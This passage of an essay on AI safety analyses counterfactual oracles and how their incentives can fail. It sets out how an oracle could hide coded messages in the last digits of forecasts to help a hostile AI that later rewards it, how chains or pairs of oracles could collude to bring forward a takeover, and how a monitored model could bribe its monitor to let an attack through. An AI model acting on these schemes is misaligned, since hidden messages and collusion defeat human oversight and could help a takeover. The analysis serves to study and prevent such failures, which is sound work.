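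Alice's engineers would have trouble noticing this influence on profit. When a single oracle publishes a forecast of 6, the profit is 7.8, and the error is a sign that the forecast affects the outcome. Once both oracles have settled at 10.39, a published forecast leads to a profit of 10.43, which looks like success because the two figures nearly match. To discover the problem, someone would have to hide both oracles' forecasts at once and see the profit drop to 6.

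For a profit forecast, the harm is a misleading number. Written answers could be worse, because a text that persuades its readers to repeat it is also self-confirming. This process does not search for such a text, but if both models started producing one, training would not remove it.

### One draw for every oracle

The commenter's argument implies that the problem could be fixed by having all the oracles use the same random draw. If one draw hides Alice's and Bob's forecasts together, the profit in erased episodes is 6, and both models learn to forecast 6. Only the source of the random numbers changes, so engineers already know how to train this way.

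Getting everyone to take part is much harder. The draw has to cover every oracle that can move the outcome, including those of rival companies, and any answers they would give later in the prediction horizon. One holdout can undo the scheme. Suppose Carol's oracle keeps its own draw, and investors respond to her forecast as strongly as to anyone else's. Investors still read her forecast during a common erasure, so the other models learn from its effects. Her model in turn learns from the effects of their forecasts, and all the forecasts return to nearly 10.5.

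A common draw also makes the missing answers more noticeable. If every oracle stops answering on the same day, investors, hospitals and ministries all lose their forecasts, and the models learn how people behave when that happens.

### A predictor with no model of itself

Another possible fix is to keep the oracle from knowing that it exists. Rubi and Johannes would prefer such an oracle, because a system that doesn't know its predictions reach the world has no reason to use them to influence it. But they see no robust way to build one. Engineers would have to find and remove the model's concept of itself, or censor its training data so thoroughly that the model couldn't infer its existence from a fact as simple as "machines can make predictions".

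John Maxwell argues in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* that even this would not be enough. Suppose a predictor has no information about itself but has some about another predictor whose forecasts always seem to come true. The first predictor makes predictions by drafting a story about the future and revising it until it is plausible. In the story, an important person consults the other predictor and acts on its forecast.

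In the company example, the predictor's first draft might have the other predictor forecast 6, which leads to a profit of 7.8. That story is implausible because the other predictor is never wrong, so the predictor changes the forecast in its story to 7.8. This raises the profit to 8.88, and the revisions continue towards 10.5. When a reader questioned this, Maxwell conceded that it wouldn't happen every time, because a change that makes one part of the story more plausible can make another part less so. He still expected a good search to end at a self-confirming story, since such stories are among the most plausible. A search that drafts a million stories with different forecasts and discards the implausible ones would keep only those in which the forecast comes true.

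Repeated use can have the same effect. If people keep asking the predictor the same question, and each time it learns how they reacted to its last answer, its answers change until they settle on a self-confirming value. Maxwell also considers a predictor that simulates a copy of itself with less computing power, which simulates a still weaker copy, and so on until the weakest one crashes. The copy just above the crash predicts a world with no forecast, and each copy further up takes another step towards a self-confirming value. These are thought experiments, and he offers no evidence that trained models work in any of these ways.

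### Predicting a world without oracles

If other oracles influence the outcome even in erased episodes, an oracle could instead predict an imaginary world in which they don't. The most obvious choice is a world in which the oracle itself doesn't exist. Rubi and Johannes point out that people in that world would still want an answer, so they would build another oracle. That oracle would also predict a world without itself, in which people build yet another. The answers passed back along this series could again reach a fixed point.

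The same thing happens if several such oracles already exist. With n of them, each predicts a world that contains the other n − 1. For the company that normally makes 6, a single oracle forecasts 6, two forecast 7.8, three forecast 8.88 and ten forecast about 10.45. Rebuilding matters more over longer horizons, because few people could build a new oracle in three months but many could in twenty years.

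The designers could rule this out by choosing a world in which oracles are impossible. Rubi and Johannes think this is necessary to avoid fixed points among interacting oracles, but such a world is very different from ours. It might still produce useful research on AI safety, but not good policies for delaying the deployment of more advanced AI. Oracles are also hard to define, since trading software makes predictions too, and people can create asset bubbles without any machine.

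Nobody knows how to train an oracle to forecast a world where oracles are impossible. Engineers can hide an answer at random, but they can't make a random sample of questions play out in such a world. Because nobody can check the forecasts, training might also favour a version of that world that is easy to predict over an accurate one.

One could describe the imaginary world to a language model and hope that it predicts accordingly. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) warns that a strange condition can lead the model to make predictions about a strange world, because it infers the most likely history that fits the condition. If the description says that nobody has an oracle in 2035, the model might infer that a war has destroyed the chip industry and forecast share prices for that world. It might also infer that somebody wrote the description to extract a hypothetical prediction. According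 to the paper, it is plausible but far from certain that a model would still answer as if the condition were true.

One reader of Rubi and Johannes's essay proposed the milder assumption that oracles exist but nobody can ever read their predictions. People in such a world would have no reason to build a second oracle, since it would be as useless as the first, and the world would otherwise be closer to ours. Another reader replied that silencing every oracle, unlike silencing one, seems to require "logical counterfactuals", or reasoning about what would follow if a logical truth were false. The first reader answered that one could treat the restriction as something like a law of nature.

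Maxwell similarly suggests asking for a prediction on the assumption that people ignore it and take no action, and that they also ignore all other very accurate predictors, present and future. If the prediction revealed a problem, people could then ask what would happen if they took a particular action.

Neither proposal includes a method for training an oracle to make predictions about a world in which nobody ever reads a prediction. If a single draw decides whether the answers of all oracles are hidden, the episodes with hidden answers are real examples of a temporary version of that world, although people in those episodes know that the answers will return.

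### Putting a simple forecaster in its place

Many of these problems arise because people who get no answer look for one elsewhere. Rubi and Johannes therefore suggest that the oracle predict what would happen if it were replaced by a much simpler system with a fixed set of forecasts. If the simple system always forecasts a profit of 5, the oracle's answer is 4.2 + 0.6 × 5 = 7.2. If it always forecasts 9, the answer is 9.6. The oracle must not influence which system replaces it, because that choice determines the answer.

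A good replacement also makes the oracle more useful. When Alice publishes a forecast of 9.6, the profit is 9.96, so the forecast is 0.36 too low. With plain erasure, she would publish 6 and miss by 1.8.

Rubi and Johannes don't describe a training procedure for this, but a small change to erasure would provide one. In a random 1% of episodes, engineers could publish the simple system's forecast instead of the oracle's and train the oracle on the outcome. Operators of other oracles would have to make the same switch at the same time, or their oracles' forecasts would still influence the outcome. Readers would also have to be unable to tell the difference, because anyone who recognised the substitute would ignore it or ask elsewhere. In those episodes, Alice would knowingly give investors a poor forecast.

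## Whether a later AI could reward an earlier oracle

Even if every other oracle is silent during an erasure, an AI that seizes control before anyone measures the outcome may still read the hidden answer. It could then make the prediction come true. A forum user called cousin_it raised this problem in the discussion of *Contest*, and Armstrong analysed it in 2019.

### The reward and the message belong to different worlds

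Suppose an oracle answers a question on Monday about a company's share price on Wednesday. On Tuesday, an AI whose goals conflict with people's takes over. It can set Wednesday's price to whatever it likes, or break open the oracle's box and enter the highest possible reward directly. It rewards the oracle only if Monday's answer contains a message that would have led people to build such an AI sooner, had they read it.

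If people read the answer, they act on the message and have a hostile AI running by Monday night, but the oracle gets no reward because every read episode earns zero. If erasure hides the answer, the message affects no one on Monday. The hostile AI still arises on Tuesday, finds the message in the store and rewards the oracle, but the message did not help create that AI.

Only erased episodes count for the oracle, so it includes the message, which people read in 99% of episodes. The argument for honest forecasts depends on E(F | E, o) being the same for every answer o. This is no longer true, because the answer can still affect the outcome through the later AI.

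The message may cost the oracle very little accuracy. Take the company whose profit averages 6 with a variance of 1. A forecast of 6 has an expected squared error of 1, and a forecast of 6.0417, with a code in the last digits, has one of about 1.0017. If q is the chance that a willing AI takes control in time and reduces the error to zero, the code is worth including when

(1 − q)(1 + 0.0417²) < 1

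which holds for any q above about 0.17%. If the code sits two digits further along, in 6.000417, a chance of one in five million is enough.

A profit between 0 and 25, rounded to one decimal place, has only about 250 possible values, so it can carry less than 8 bits of information. Rounding would be a serious obstacle for an oracle that forecasts numbers, but an oracle that writes essays has room for full instructions.

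Even a low-bandwidth oracle could face a milder version of the problem. Suppose it must recommend one of several plans and gets a higher reward the better the chosen plan turns out. If one plan would stop a hostile AI and another would let that AI win and give the oracle the maximum reward, the oracle has an incentive to recommend the second.

### What each side must be willing to do

The oracle needs only causal reasoning to do this, because its answer causes the later AI to help it. The help arrives within the current episode, so myopia doesn't remove the incentive. A consequence-blind oracle would leave the message out, because it doesn't choose answers for their effects.

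The later AI needs a more unusual kind of reasoning. As Dai pointed out in the discussion of *Contest*, it must accept a counterfactual mugging, giving something up in its own world for a benefit in a world where the draw went the other way. A CDT agent that first appears on Tuesday would refuse, because nobody read Monday's answer and rewarding the oracle now can't change that.

An updateless AI would compare the two policies as they stood before the draw. Let G be what it gains if people read the message and build an AI with its goals a day early, and C what it costs to set the share price. If the oracle responds to the policy and the message works, then at an erasure rate of 1% the policy of paying is worth

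0.99 × G − 0.01 × C

The policy is worth adopting whenever G is more than C/99. This condition is very easy to meet, because an AI that already controls the market can set one price with almost no effort. The lower the erasure rate, the less often the AI has to do this.

The oracle and the later AI can't negotiate, so the oracle has to predict which AI will arise, what goals it will have and whether it will give the reward, and then write a message that serves those goals. This might be feasible two days ahead, but it is much harder twenty years ahead. One commenter suggested that many possible AIs with different goals might compete for the oracle's help, and that the resulting noise could offer some protection. A friendly AI might also reward an oracle for helping it arrive sooner, though Armstrong notes that this would be far less harmful.

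### A chain of three oracles

The backward chain, called a "bucket chain" in discussions of it, extends the bargain to oracles whose horizons end before the hostile AI would arise. Suppose that, if every oracle were honest, a hostile AI would take control at noon on 10 March. Three oracles, A, B and C, answer at 9 a.m. on successive days, and each outcome is measured at 9 a.m. two days later. Suppose also that if people read a message, they have the AI running by that evening.

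| Oracle | Answers | Outcome measured | AI that pays if erasure hides the answer | AI that results if people read the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 9 March | 11 March | The one that arises by itself on 10 March | Running on the evening of 9 March |
| B | 8 March | 10 March | The one built from C's message on 9 March | Running on the evening of 8 March |
| A | 7 March | 9 March | The one built from B's message on 8 March | Running on the evening of 7 March |

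Only oracle C can make a deal with the original AI, which has 21 hours to arrange C's outcome. B's outcome has already been measured by then. But C's message would create an AI on the evening of 9 March, and that AI would have all night to help B. B therefore includes a message too, which gives A an AI to make a deal with on 8 March.

When A's answer is hidden, people still read B's 99 times out of 100, so A can be fairly confident of its reward. If erasure hides both, the next AI to arrive is the one from C's message, which comes about half a day too late to reward A. When people read A's answer, the hostile AI is running on the evening of 7 March, more than two and a half days before it would have arisen by itself. cousin_it feared that with more oracles, such messages could be passed back from decades ahead.

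The horizons must overlap, but they don't have to last two days. Each message must also produce an AI, or make one more likely to appear, before the previous oracle's outcome is settled. A message that only makes a takeover more likely next year doesn't help an oracle whose horizon ends this week. The AI then needs enough time and power to control whatever the scorer measures, and it must be willing to reward the previous oracle.

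The evening deadlines make the example hard to believe. Few messages could get people to build and release a hostile AI in half a day, and that AI would then have to take over before the next morning. Horizons of several years make both steps easier, but the oracle then has to guess correctly about an AI further in the future.

Armstrong added one more condition, that some hostile AI would have arisen even if every oracle had been honest. On this view, the chain can only make such an AI arrive sooner. A commenter doubted this, asking whether two oracles with independent erasures could cooperate to bring about an AI that rewarded them both. Armstrong then updated his analysis with a reminder that oracles able to make such bargains could produce a hostile AI directly.

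Even without that possibility, the condition gives only limited reassurance. The hostile AI has to arise in a world where an oracle has just gone silent, and cousin_it observed that if a project to build safe AI depends on oracles, losing their answers could let a hostile AI win. This led cousin_it to conclude that people shouldn't use oracles with long answers at all. Dai thought that too categorical, since an oracle might still be the best option in some circumstances.

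### Ways to break the chain

Armstrong's most direct remedy is to change what counts as an erasure. Oracle A would get its reward only if erasure hid both its own answer and every other oracle's until A's outcome was known. In those episodes nobody reads B's message, so no AI appears on 8 March to reward A. In the discussion of *Contest*, cousin_it accepted a similar rule, under which people stop using oracles for N days whenever erasure hides an answer with a horizon of N days. Insurance could compensate the clients who had to wait.

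With one question a day, a three-month horizon and an erasure rate of 1%, this rule would give about 100 days of answers on average, followed by 90 days of silence. If a thousand oracles each made their own daily draw, about ten erasures would happen every day and the silence would never end. The oracles would therefore have to share one draw, which brings back the difficulty of getting everyone to take part. The rule also doesn't remove the last link, because Oracle C can still make a deal with the AI of 10 March, which no oracle's message produced.

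Another remedy is to allow only very short horizons. If no oracle forecasts more than a few minutes ahead, a hostile AI has to take over the world and reward the oracle within those minutes. Armstrong sees this as a general reason to let oracles with shorter horizons give longer answers. But people could then no longer ask about next quarter's share prices or next year's research. They would be tempted to stretch the limit because longer forecasts are more useful, and cousin_it pointed out that an oracle's safety now depends on whether people keep to the limit later.

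A single gap between predictions can also break the chain. Suppose everyone agrees that no prediction may be open at noon on 8 March. Oracle A can then forecast only up to that moment, and B can start only afterwards. B's answer may still contain a message, but any AI that results will come too late to reward A. Every oracle before the gap is safe as long as no hostile AI arises by itself before then.

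One gap is a minor restriction when questions cover only the next two days. With a gap on 1 January 2040, however, a question asked in December 2039 could cover only the next few weeks, and one asked at the start of 2035 could cover at most the next five years. A single oracle that ignores the gap can reconnect the two halves of the chain.

Armstrong also considers restricting the later AIs. If every potentially hostile AI cares only about the future, none will reward the oracle to gain an earlier start that it can no longer get. Developers might find it easier to control how an AI reasons about past events than to give it good goals, but they would have to succeed with every AI that could take over. Causal reasoning might not be enough either, because a CDT agent that existed before the draw but had not yet gained power could have reason to commit itself to rewarding the oracle.

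### A reward that a shutdown cancels

The remaining proposal is to guard the oracle by having its operators shut it down, without a reward, if a takeover seems imminent. To reward the oracle, a hostile AI would then have to defeat the oracle's shutdown system. Armstrong thinks it may be easier to protect such a system from an attacker outside the box than from the AI inside it.

He suggests combining the guard with a heavily discounted reward. The oracle forecasts a quantity over the whole next year and, if erasure hides the forecasts, receives a stream of rewards for accuracy. Later rewards count for much less. No reward is final until the end of the year, and a shutdown cancels them all.

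Suppose the oracle can earn up to 1 point a month, honest forecasts earn 0.8 on average, and each month counts half as much as the one before. The weights for the twelve months add up to almost 2, so an honest oracle expects about 1.6 points. A hostile AI takes control after six months. The last six months have a combined weight of only 0.031, so raising every score from 0.8 to 1 adds about 0.006. If accepting this help adds a probability s of a shutdown, the oracle benefits only when

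(1 − s) × 1.606 > 1.600

so it would refuse if the added risk were more than about 0.4%. Without the discount, an honest oracle would expect 9.6 points and the AI could add 1.2, which would justify a risk of up to 11%.

This argument has a weakness. Nobody reads the hidden message, so it doesn't cause the takeover in the erased episode or make the operators more likely to see one coming. The added risk comes only from the AI's attempt to reward the oracle, for instance if tampering with a price sets off an alarm. If the AI can give the reward without anyone noticing, s is zero and even 0.006 points may be worth having. The oracle could put its message in the forecast for the twelfth month, where an error counts 1/2,048 as much as in the first.

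The cancellation rule also lets the hostile AI threaten the oracle. Once the AI controls the shutdown switch, it can cancel all 1.6 points if the oracle left the message out. The threat of losing 1.6 points is a far stronger incentive than a bonus of 0.006. Making each month's reward final immediately would remove the threat, and the discount would still keep the bonus small. But any discount this steep gives the oracle little reason to forecast the later months carefully.

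Armstrong thinks the best solution is to prevent hostile AIs altogether, if people can. But that solution would come too late for anyone who hoped to use oracles to help achieve it.

### The same bargain with trained models

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* also considers retroactive rewards. It discusses AIs that pursue whatever makes training favour them, such as high reward or being chosen for use, and speculates that some might help with a takeover because they expect future AIs to reward them afterwards. This would require an AI to care about rewards that come long after its present task, which a counterfactual oracle need not do because its reward arrives before the episode ends.

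Redwood Research also describes a case in which one AI makes the offer openly. A developer uses one copy of a model to monitor another for misbehaviour, and the monitored copy argues that once it has taken over, it will reward the monitor for letting its attack through. The AI that benefits is also the one that gives the reward, so it doesn't have to accept a counterfactual mugging. But the monitor has to trust a promise from an AI that will no longer need its help when the reward is due.

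The essay also offers some support for short horizons. According to the essay, an AI rewarded after one small task, such as building a single training environment, is unlikely to disempower people before the reward arrives. A takeover becomes much more plausible if the AI treats its whole period of use as one episode.

A myopic AI might still respond to a reward it believed would come within the current episode. Redwood Research credits Carlsmith with suggesting that such an AI might think a future AI was simulating it and rewarding it for helping with a takeover. Dai lists a similar problem for oracles. An oracle might conclude that it is probably in a simulation whose operators will change its training signal at a particular moment. It would then give the answer the operators wanted, even in the real world if it couldn't tell the difference.

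### Predicting a takeover without any bargain

Dai also describes a simpler danger, in which an oracle correctly predicts that a hostile agent, such as an AI or an unfriendly government, will control its training signal by the time the label arrives. The oracle then gives the answer that the agent will reward, which may benefit the agent at the user's expense. This can happen even if the oracle is consequence-blind, because it doesn't depend on the oracle trying to help anyone.

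Suppose Alice asks for the text of next year's most popular post on AI safety, and the scorer gives one point for an exact match. The oracle assigns a 5% chance to a hostile AI controlling the forum by then, and it can predict exactly what that AI would post. If people are still writing the posts, no single text has more than a 1% chance of being the most popular. The hostile text therefore has a 5% chance of matching, against at most 0.95% for any human text. An accurate oracle gives Alice the hostile text, although a takeover is unlikely. Giving credit for similar texts would weaken this effect, because one answer could resemble many human posts.

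The agent might publish the text to influence people in the world where they read the oracle's answer, which would again require updateless reasoning. It might also publish the text for reasons unrelated to the oracle. For example, a government that filled the forum with propaganda would affect the oracle's answer even if it had never heard of the oracle. When a participant in the discussion of *Contest* said that another AI might write the predicted posts, the suggested remedy was to predict a more secure forum, such as a private one within a research team. This would make a takeover of the forum less likely but still possible.

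Asking for something very impressive increases the danger. *Conditioning Predictive Models* compares this to chess: an exceptionally strong game from 1990 was probably played by people, but one from 2022 was almost certainly played by a machine. Suppose a predictor thinks there is a 2% chance that a hostile AI will exist next year. It expects such an AI to publish an apparent solution to AI alignment half the time, and people to publish one with a probability of 0.5% if no such AI exists. If Alice asks it to assume that a solution has appeared, the chance that a hostile AI is behind it becomes

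(0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.005) ≈ 67%

The predictor doesn't need to be superintelligent to pose this risk, because even a rough imitation of a manipulative text might be dangerous. *Conditioning Predictive Models* concludes that, without a remedy, such predictions are safe only if the future was already going to be safe. It describes predicting what people would produce without AI as more promising.

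The conditional question in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* has the system assume that its output disappears at once. This makes a bargain with a later AI harder, because that AI would have no stored message to inspect. But the hypothetical world can still contain a hostile AI that writes the text the system is trying to predict.

cousin_it's original warning was about people passing such text back themselves, through the contest entry that asks for a message from a week ahead. If each message repeats what the next week's oracle predicted, a chain of ten oracles can carry news back from ten weeks ahead. If a hostile AI takes over in the tenth week, it writes the last message, which reaches the present if all ten predictions are accurate.

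One commenter proposed limiting what people read. If there is a 1% chance that a hostile AI will arise within a month, a message drawn at random from the oracle's forecast has a 1% chance of being the AI's work. People could instead ask only whether a line of research has more than a 20% chance of succeeding. A hostile AI accounts for at most one percentage point of that forecast, so in worlds without one, "yes" still means a chance above 19% and "no" means a chance of at most 21%. The AI can then influence at most one bit, which can at most double the chance of any outcome the AI pursues, but ten such answers could in principle multiply a small chance by about a thousand.

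## Whether oracles could cooperate without communicating

A later AI can reward an oracle only if somebody builds it before the episode ends. Other oracles could cause it to be built in time, and they might do so without communicating if each expects the others to reason as it does. A reader raised an early version of this worry in response to the announcement of Armstrong and O'Rorke's paper.

### A bad answer as evidence about earlier oracles

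Some answers might free every later oracle as well as the one that gave them, for instance because the freed oracle takes power and opens the other boxes. Let K be the set of such answers. The reader pointed out that an oracle that gives an answer in K has reason to think that earlier oracles did too, since they probably faced the same choice and reasoned the same way:

P(an earlier oracle answered in K | this one answers in K) > P(an earlier oracle answered in K)

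The oracle would then think it more likely that something will free it in the few moments before it shuts down. Separate episodes don't prevent this, because the rescue would come during the current one.

A small shift in belief can be enough. Suppose being freed brings a reward of 1. When erasure hides the answer, an honest one earns 0.8 on average and one in K earns 0, and the erasure rate is 1%. If the oracle would put the chance of a rescue at 1% after answering honestly, it expects

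0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.8 ≈ 0.018

If an answer in K would raise that chance to 3%, the oracle expects a reward of 0.03 from giving one. It would prefer such an answer if the chance rose above about 1.8%. Honesty is rewarded only in the rare erased episodes, so it adds less than 0.01 to the expected reward, and slightly better news about the past outweighs it.

An oracle's answer changes its belief about the past but not the past. Suppose Monday's and Friday's oracles run the same program on the same input. The program's output for that input was already fixed on Monday. Friday's oracle learns that output by choosing its own answer, but Monday's answer would have been the same if nobody had ever switched Friday's oracle on.

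An EDT oracle still prefers the better news, so it compares 0.03 with 0.018 and answers in K. A CDT oracle uses the same chance of rescue for both answers, because it can't affect what Monday's oracle did, so it counts only the 0.008 it would lose. An FDT oracle agrees with EDT if Monday's oracle really ran the same reasoning. If the two oracles are alike only because a flaw in their training data makes both prone to certain phrases, the FDT oracle treats the flaw like the smoker's lesion and answers honestly. Levinstein and Soares defend this use of the link between identical reasoners in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. They argue that an agent controls the output of its own algorithm, so it also controls what its twin does.

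An oracle freed last year would have changed the world by now, so an oracle still in its box and answering questions about share prices has good evidence that none got out. This weakens the worry, because any rescue would have to be under way but not yet visible. That should keep the chance of rescue small, although the oracle in the example needs a rise of less than one percentage point.

The same reasoning can undo myopia. Rubi and Johannes call an oracle acausal if it considers everything its prediction is evidence for, including things the prediction can't cause. Suppose a fresh copy of such an oracle answers one question a day. Each copy can shade its answer in a way that adds 0.04 to its own expected squared error but steadies the next day's outcome, which cuts the next copy's error from 1 to 0.5. A myopic CDT copy won't do this. A myopic EDT copy might believe there is a 90% chance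 that yesterday's copy shaded its answer if it shades its own, and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Leaving aside the rare days when erasure hid yesterday's answer, it expects an error of 0.59 if it shades and 0.95 if it doesn't. Every copy therefore shades its answer, and together they behave like one oracle that plans ahead, even though each cares only about its own episode.

If today's question already reveals whether yesterday's copy helped, an EDT copy learns nothing more about that from its own choice, so it stops shading its answers. A UDT copy may keep shading its answers because it fixes its policy before it looks at the question.

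Rubi and Johannes equate consequence-blindness with following a "lonely" version of causal decision theory (CDT). An oracle that reasons causally ignores outcomes that its prediction is only evidence for. If it is also lonely, it ignores its influence on other agents, which is the only way its prediction could affect the world. Rubi and Johannes consider such an oracle ideal for safety but unlikely to arise by default, and they don't know how to train one.

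### Two oracles that reward each other

Armstrong described a bargain that needs only two counterfactual oracles. Each hides in its answer the design of an AI that would give the other the highest possible reward. If people read the first oracle's answer while erasure hides the second's, they build the first oracle's AI, which rewards the second oracle. If they read the second's answer and the first's is erased, the second oracle's AI rewards the first. Each oracle therefore helps the other in episodes where it would get no reward anyway, and is rewarded in episodes where its own answer is erased.

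The AI doesn't need to open either box, since it only has to control the quantity that the scorer measures. It also doesn't have to accept a counterfactual mugging, because the oracle that designs it can build the payment into the AI's goals. Unlike the backward chain, the bargain works even if no hostile AI would have arisen on its own.

Suppose both erasure rates are 1% and the draws are independent. Only episodes in which erasure hides an oracle's own answer count toward its average reward. In those episodes, an honest answer earns 0.8 whatever the other oracle does. A manipulative answer earns 1 if the other oracle's AI arranges that reward and 0 otherwise. If both oracles manipulate, people read the other oracle's message in 99% of these episodes, so the average reward is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99.

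| This oracle's choice | Reward if the other is honest | Reward if the other manipulates |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Manipulative | 0 | 0.99 |

Both oracles being honest is an equilibrium, and so is both manipulating, because neither oracle gains by switching alone. If both are honest, an oracle that switches drops from 0.8 to 0. If both manipulate, one that switches drops from 0.99 to 0.8. Game theorists call this pattern a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone.

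An FDT oracle that knows the other oracle reasons the same way considers only the matching pairs and chooses 0.99 over 0.8. Armstrong notes that two FDT oracles might still fail to settle on a deal if several were possible.

Frequent erasure makes the bargain less attractive. The bargain scores 0.2 more than honesty when people read the other oracle's message and 0.8 less when erasure hides both messages, so honesty is better at any erasure rate above 20%. But the loss is 0.8 only if manipulation ruins the answer. As Armstrong says, the message could sit in the least significant part of the output. If a forecast with a code in its last digits still scores 0.799 when erasure hides both messages, the bargain is better than honesty at any erasure rate below about 99.5%.

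If a single draw hides both answers together, neither oracle's AI ever appears in an episode that counts for the other, so the bargain fails. Armstrong warns that this works only if the oracles are sure that one draw covers them all. An oracle that suspects there are others with their own draws could design an AI that searches for them and rewards those that would have done the same. The same problem arises when only one oracle is built, if it thinks there may be more.

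A reader of this argument worried that an oracle asked for tomorrow's weather might therefore try to manipulate people, hoping that other oracles like it would do the same. Armstrong replied that the oracle's message would have to produce an AI in time and that erasure would have to hide the other oracle's answer, so he didn't think the probability was too high at first. The reader answered that no new AI is needed if some argument could persuade people to reward every oracle that gives it. To give the reward, people would rerun an oracle's program to see what it had predicted, then tell it that the prediction had come true.

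### How alike the oracles have to be

Oracles from rival companies won't run identical programs, and critics of FDT object that nobody can say when two different programs count as the same algorithm. The philosopher Will MacAskill gives the example of a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign on positive numbers and leaves it off negative ones. Whether it runs the same algorithm as an ordinary one seems to depend on how one reads the sign.

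*pragmatic fdt and predictors as game theory 1* tries to avoid the question. Its agent starts from the CDT choice, then looks for a process in the world that matches its own decision process once inputs and outputs are relabelled, as the two calculators match once you flip the signs. It departs from CDT only if acting on the match has a higher expected value, after allowing for the chance that the match isn't real. For the oracles in the table, the expected value of manipulation is 0.99 times the probability that the match is real, so an oracle must be at least 81% sure that the other's choice tracks its own before it manipulates.

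An exact copy passes easily. For different programs, the essay suggests testing many inputs to find one on which they disagree. A boxed oracle has little opportunity to do this with a rival's model, although it may have learned a good deal from its training data about how such models behave. With the code that loses only 0.001, it would need to be only about 0.5% sure.

### Whether causal reasoning is enough

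The obvious remedy is to build oracles that follow CDT. Armstrong states that two CDT oracles will not trade with each other, and he lists several counterfactual CDT oracles as a safe arrangement. The table supports only part of this. A CDT oracle won't treat its own manipulation as a reason to expect the other's, so it has no reason to leave the honest equilibrium. But mutual manipulation is an equilibrium too, and Armstrong's own set-up makes a manipulative message the best reply to a manipulative message. Let p be the probability that the other oracle manipulates. A CDT oracle manipulates when

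0.99 × p > 0.8

or when p is above about 81%. With the cheap code, it does so when p is above about 0.5%.

Several CDT oracles are therefore safe as long as each expects the others to be honest. Perhaps they would expect this, since honesty is the natural starting point. But an oracle could come to expect otherwise from a leaked record of past manipulation, or from reading discussions like Armstrong's. If an oracle loses almost nothing by hiding a code, a slight suspicion that the others are dishonest would be enough to make it hide one.

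Armstrong's own objection to CDT is that an oracle following it can still manipulate if another oracle has a different design. He argues that people would have other solutions if they controlled every oracle, so the case to plan for is one in which somebody else runs an oracle with a different design or weaker security. Suppose oracle 1 follows CDT, oracle 2 follows FDT and each knows the other's code. Before oracle 1 decides, oracle 2 commits to manipulating. Oracle 1 sees this in the code, compares 0.99 with 0.8 and manipulates as well.

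Oracle 2 doesn't need to commit in advance if its decision theory leads it to manipulate regardless of what oracle 1 does, and oracle 1 can predict this. If oracle 1 couldn't, oracle 2 might manipulate alone and earn 0, so oracle 2 has good reason to make its reasoning easy to follow. Armstrong compares this to extortion, because oracle 2 can commit to its threat while oracle 1 can't commit to resisting. But he concludes that it is closer to trade, since both oracles do better than they would by being honest.

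CDT has another drawback if designers want an oracle with accurate beliefs. The essay on pragmatic FDT imagines a predictor that runs the same prediction of an agent twice, once before the agent chooses and once after, and then looks at the choice. A CDT agent expects the two predictions to agree but can't treat either as linked to its choice, however often it has seen them match that choice. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) constructed a case in which this leads a CDT agent to accept a bet that loses money on average. *ACDT* describes a modified CDT agent that can add acausal arrows to its model of the world and tries to work out which model is right. The agent is meant to behave like an FDT agent in many problems. If a learning system could make the same change by itself, designers who wanted it to keep using CDT would have to stop it from learning something true.

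### Armstrong's rule for refusing every bargain

Making oracle 1 an FDT agent wouldn't help, because both oracles would then take the deal. Armstrong instead combines the two theories in a rule he calls anti-FDT, or AFDT. The rule requires a harmless default action, written a∅, such as a blank answer.

The oracle first reasons like an FDT agent that knows it will take the default action. It assumes that every copy or simulation of itself also outputs a∅, and works out what the rest of the world would do in that case. It then holds that picture fixed and chooses its real answer by its causal effects alone, as if the answer had no connection with the assumption it has just made. In symbols, it chooses the answer a that maximises

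E[R | do_F(AFDT = a∅), do_C(a)]

Here "do" marks something the agent sets by assumption rather than learns from observation. The subscript F refers to a graph that includes links between copies of an algorithm, and C refers to a graph with only causal links.

In the example, oracle 1 first supposes that it gives a blank answer. Oracle 2 would then earn 0 by manipulating and 0.8 by being honest, so oracle 1 concludes that oracle 2 will be honest. Given that, oracle 1 also earns more by being honest. Oracle 2 can predict this reasoning and has nobody to trade with.

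This works only if the default is harmless. Armstrong notes that when an AFDT agent plays a stag hunt against itself, it ends up taking its default action. The two-oracle game is a stag hunt, so oracles whose default was the manipulative message would still send it.

An adversarial oracle 2 can also pretend that its answer is a fixed fact about the world. If oracle 2 really would manipulate regardless of what oracle 1 did, an oracle 1 that follows AFDT would join in, so oracle 2 gains by pretending. Oracle 1 has to notice that oracle 2 would gain nothing by manipulating if oracle 1 gave a blank answer. It also has to notice if an earlier agent built oracle 2 to be stubborn for this purpose, and then ask what that agent would have done. Armstrong thinks this is easier for an AFDT agent, which refuses both extortion and fair trade, than for an FDT agent, which must tell them apart. But an AFDT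 agent still has to recognise them, and a rival company's oracle might manipulate for reasons unrelated to any bargain.

His verdicts on different arrangements are as follows.

| Arrangement | Armstrong's verdict |
|---|---|
| Oracles whose episodes don't overlap | Seems safe, if each knows its own position |
| Counterfactual oracles that all follow CDT | Seems safe |
| Counterfactual oracles of which all but one follow AFDT | Seems safe |
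| Counterfactual oracles that follow AFDT or CDT | Seems safe |
| Low-bandwidth oracles in any of the last three mixtures, answering at the same time and in isolation | Seems safe |
| Oracles that all follow FDT, or a mixture of FDT and CDT | Could be dangerous |
| Low-bandwidth oracles that answer in turn | Could be dangerous |

The entries that rely on CDT oracles depend on the condition about expectations. In a mixed group, an AFDT oracle reaches the honest equilibrium by reasoning, but its CDT partners must expect it to do so.

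Armstrong doesn't recommend AFDT for an AI that acts in the world, because an AFDT agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and defects against its own copy. He also says that such an agent would design a successor that didn't follow AFDT and that training might remove the rule, so engineers would have to keep checking that it was still there.

An AFDT oracle also reasons from a false assumption. Suppose investors in the company that normally makes 6 read whichever forecast erasure leaves visible. The AFDT oracle assumes that it will give a blank answer and that the other oracle will therefore forecast 6, so it forecasts a profit of 7.8. The other oracle foresees this and forecasts 8.88. When erasure hides the AFDT oracle's forecast, investors see 8.88 and the profit is about 9.53, about 1.7 more than the AFDT oracle predicted. Armstrong describes this as the downside of rejecting all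 offers and making others adjust.

He also considered a variant that finds the FDT solution first and then lets the agent change its own action. That agent can only keep deals that are equilibria, so it does badly in a prisoner's dilemma with its copy and well in a stag hunt. He notes that this variant doesn't stop oracles from colluding.

### Low-bandwidth oracles that answer in turn

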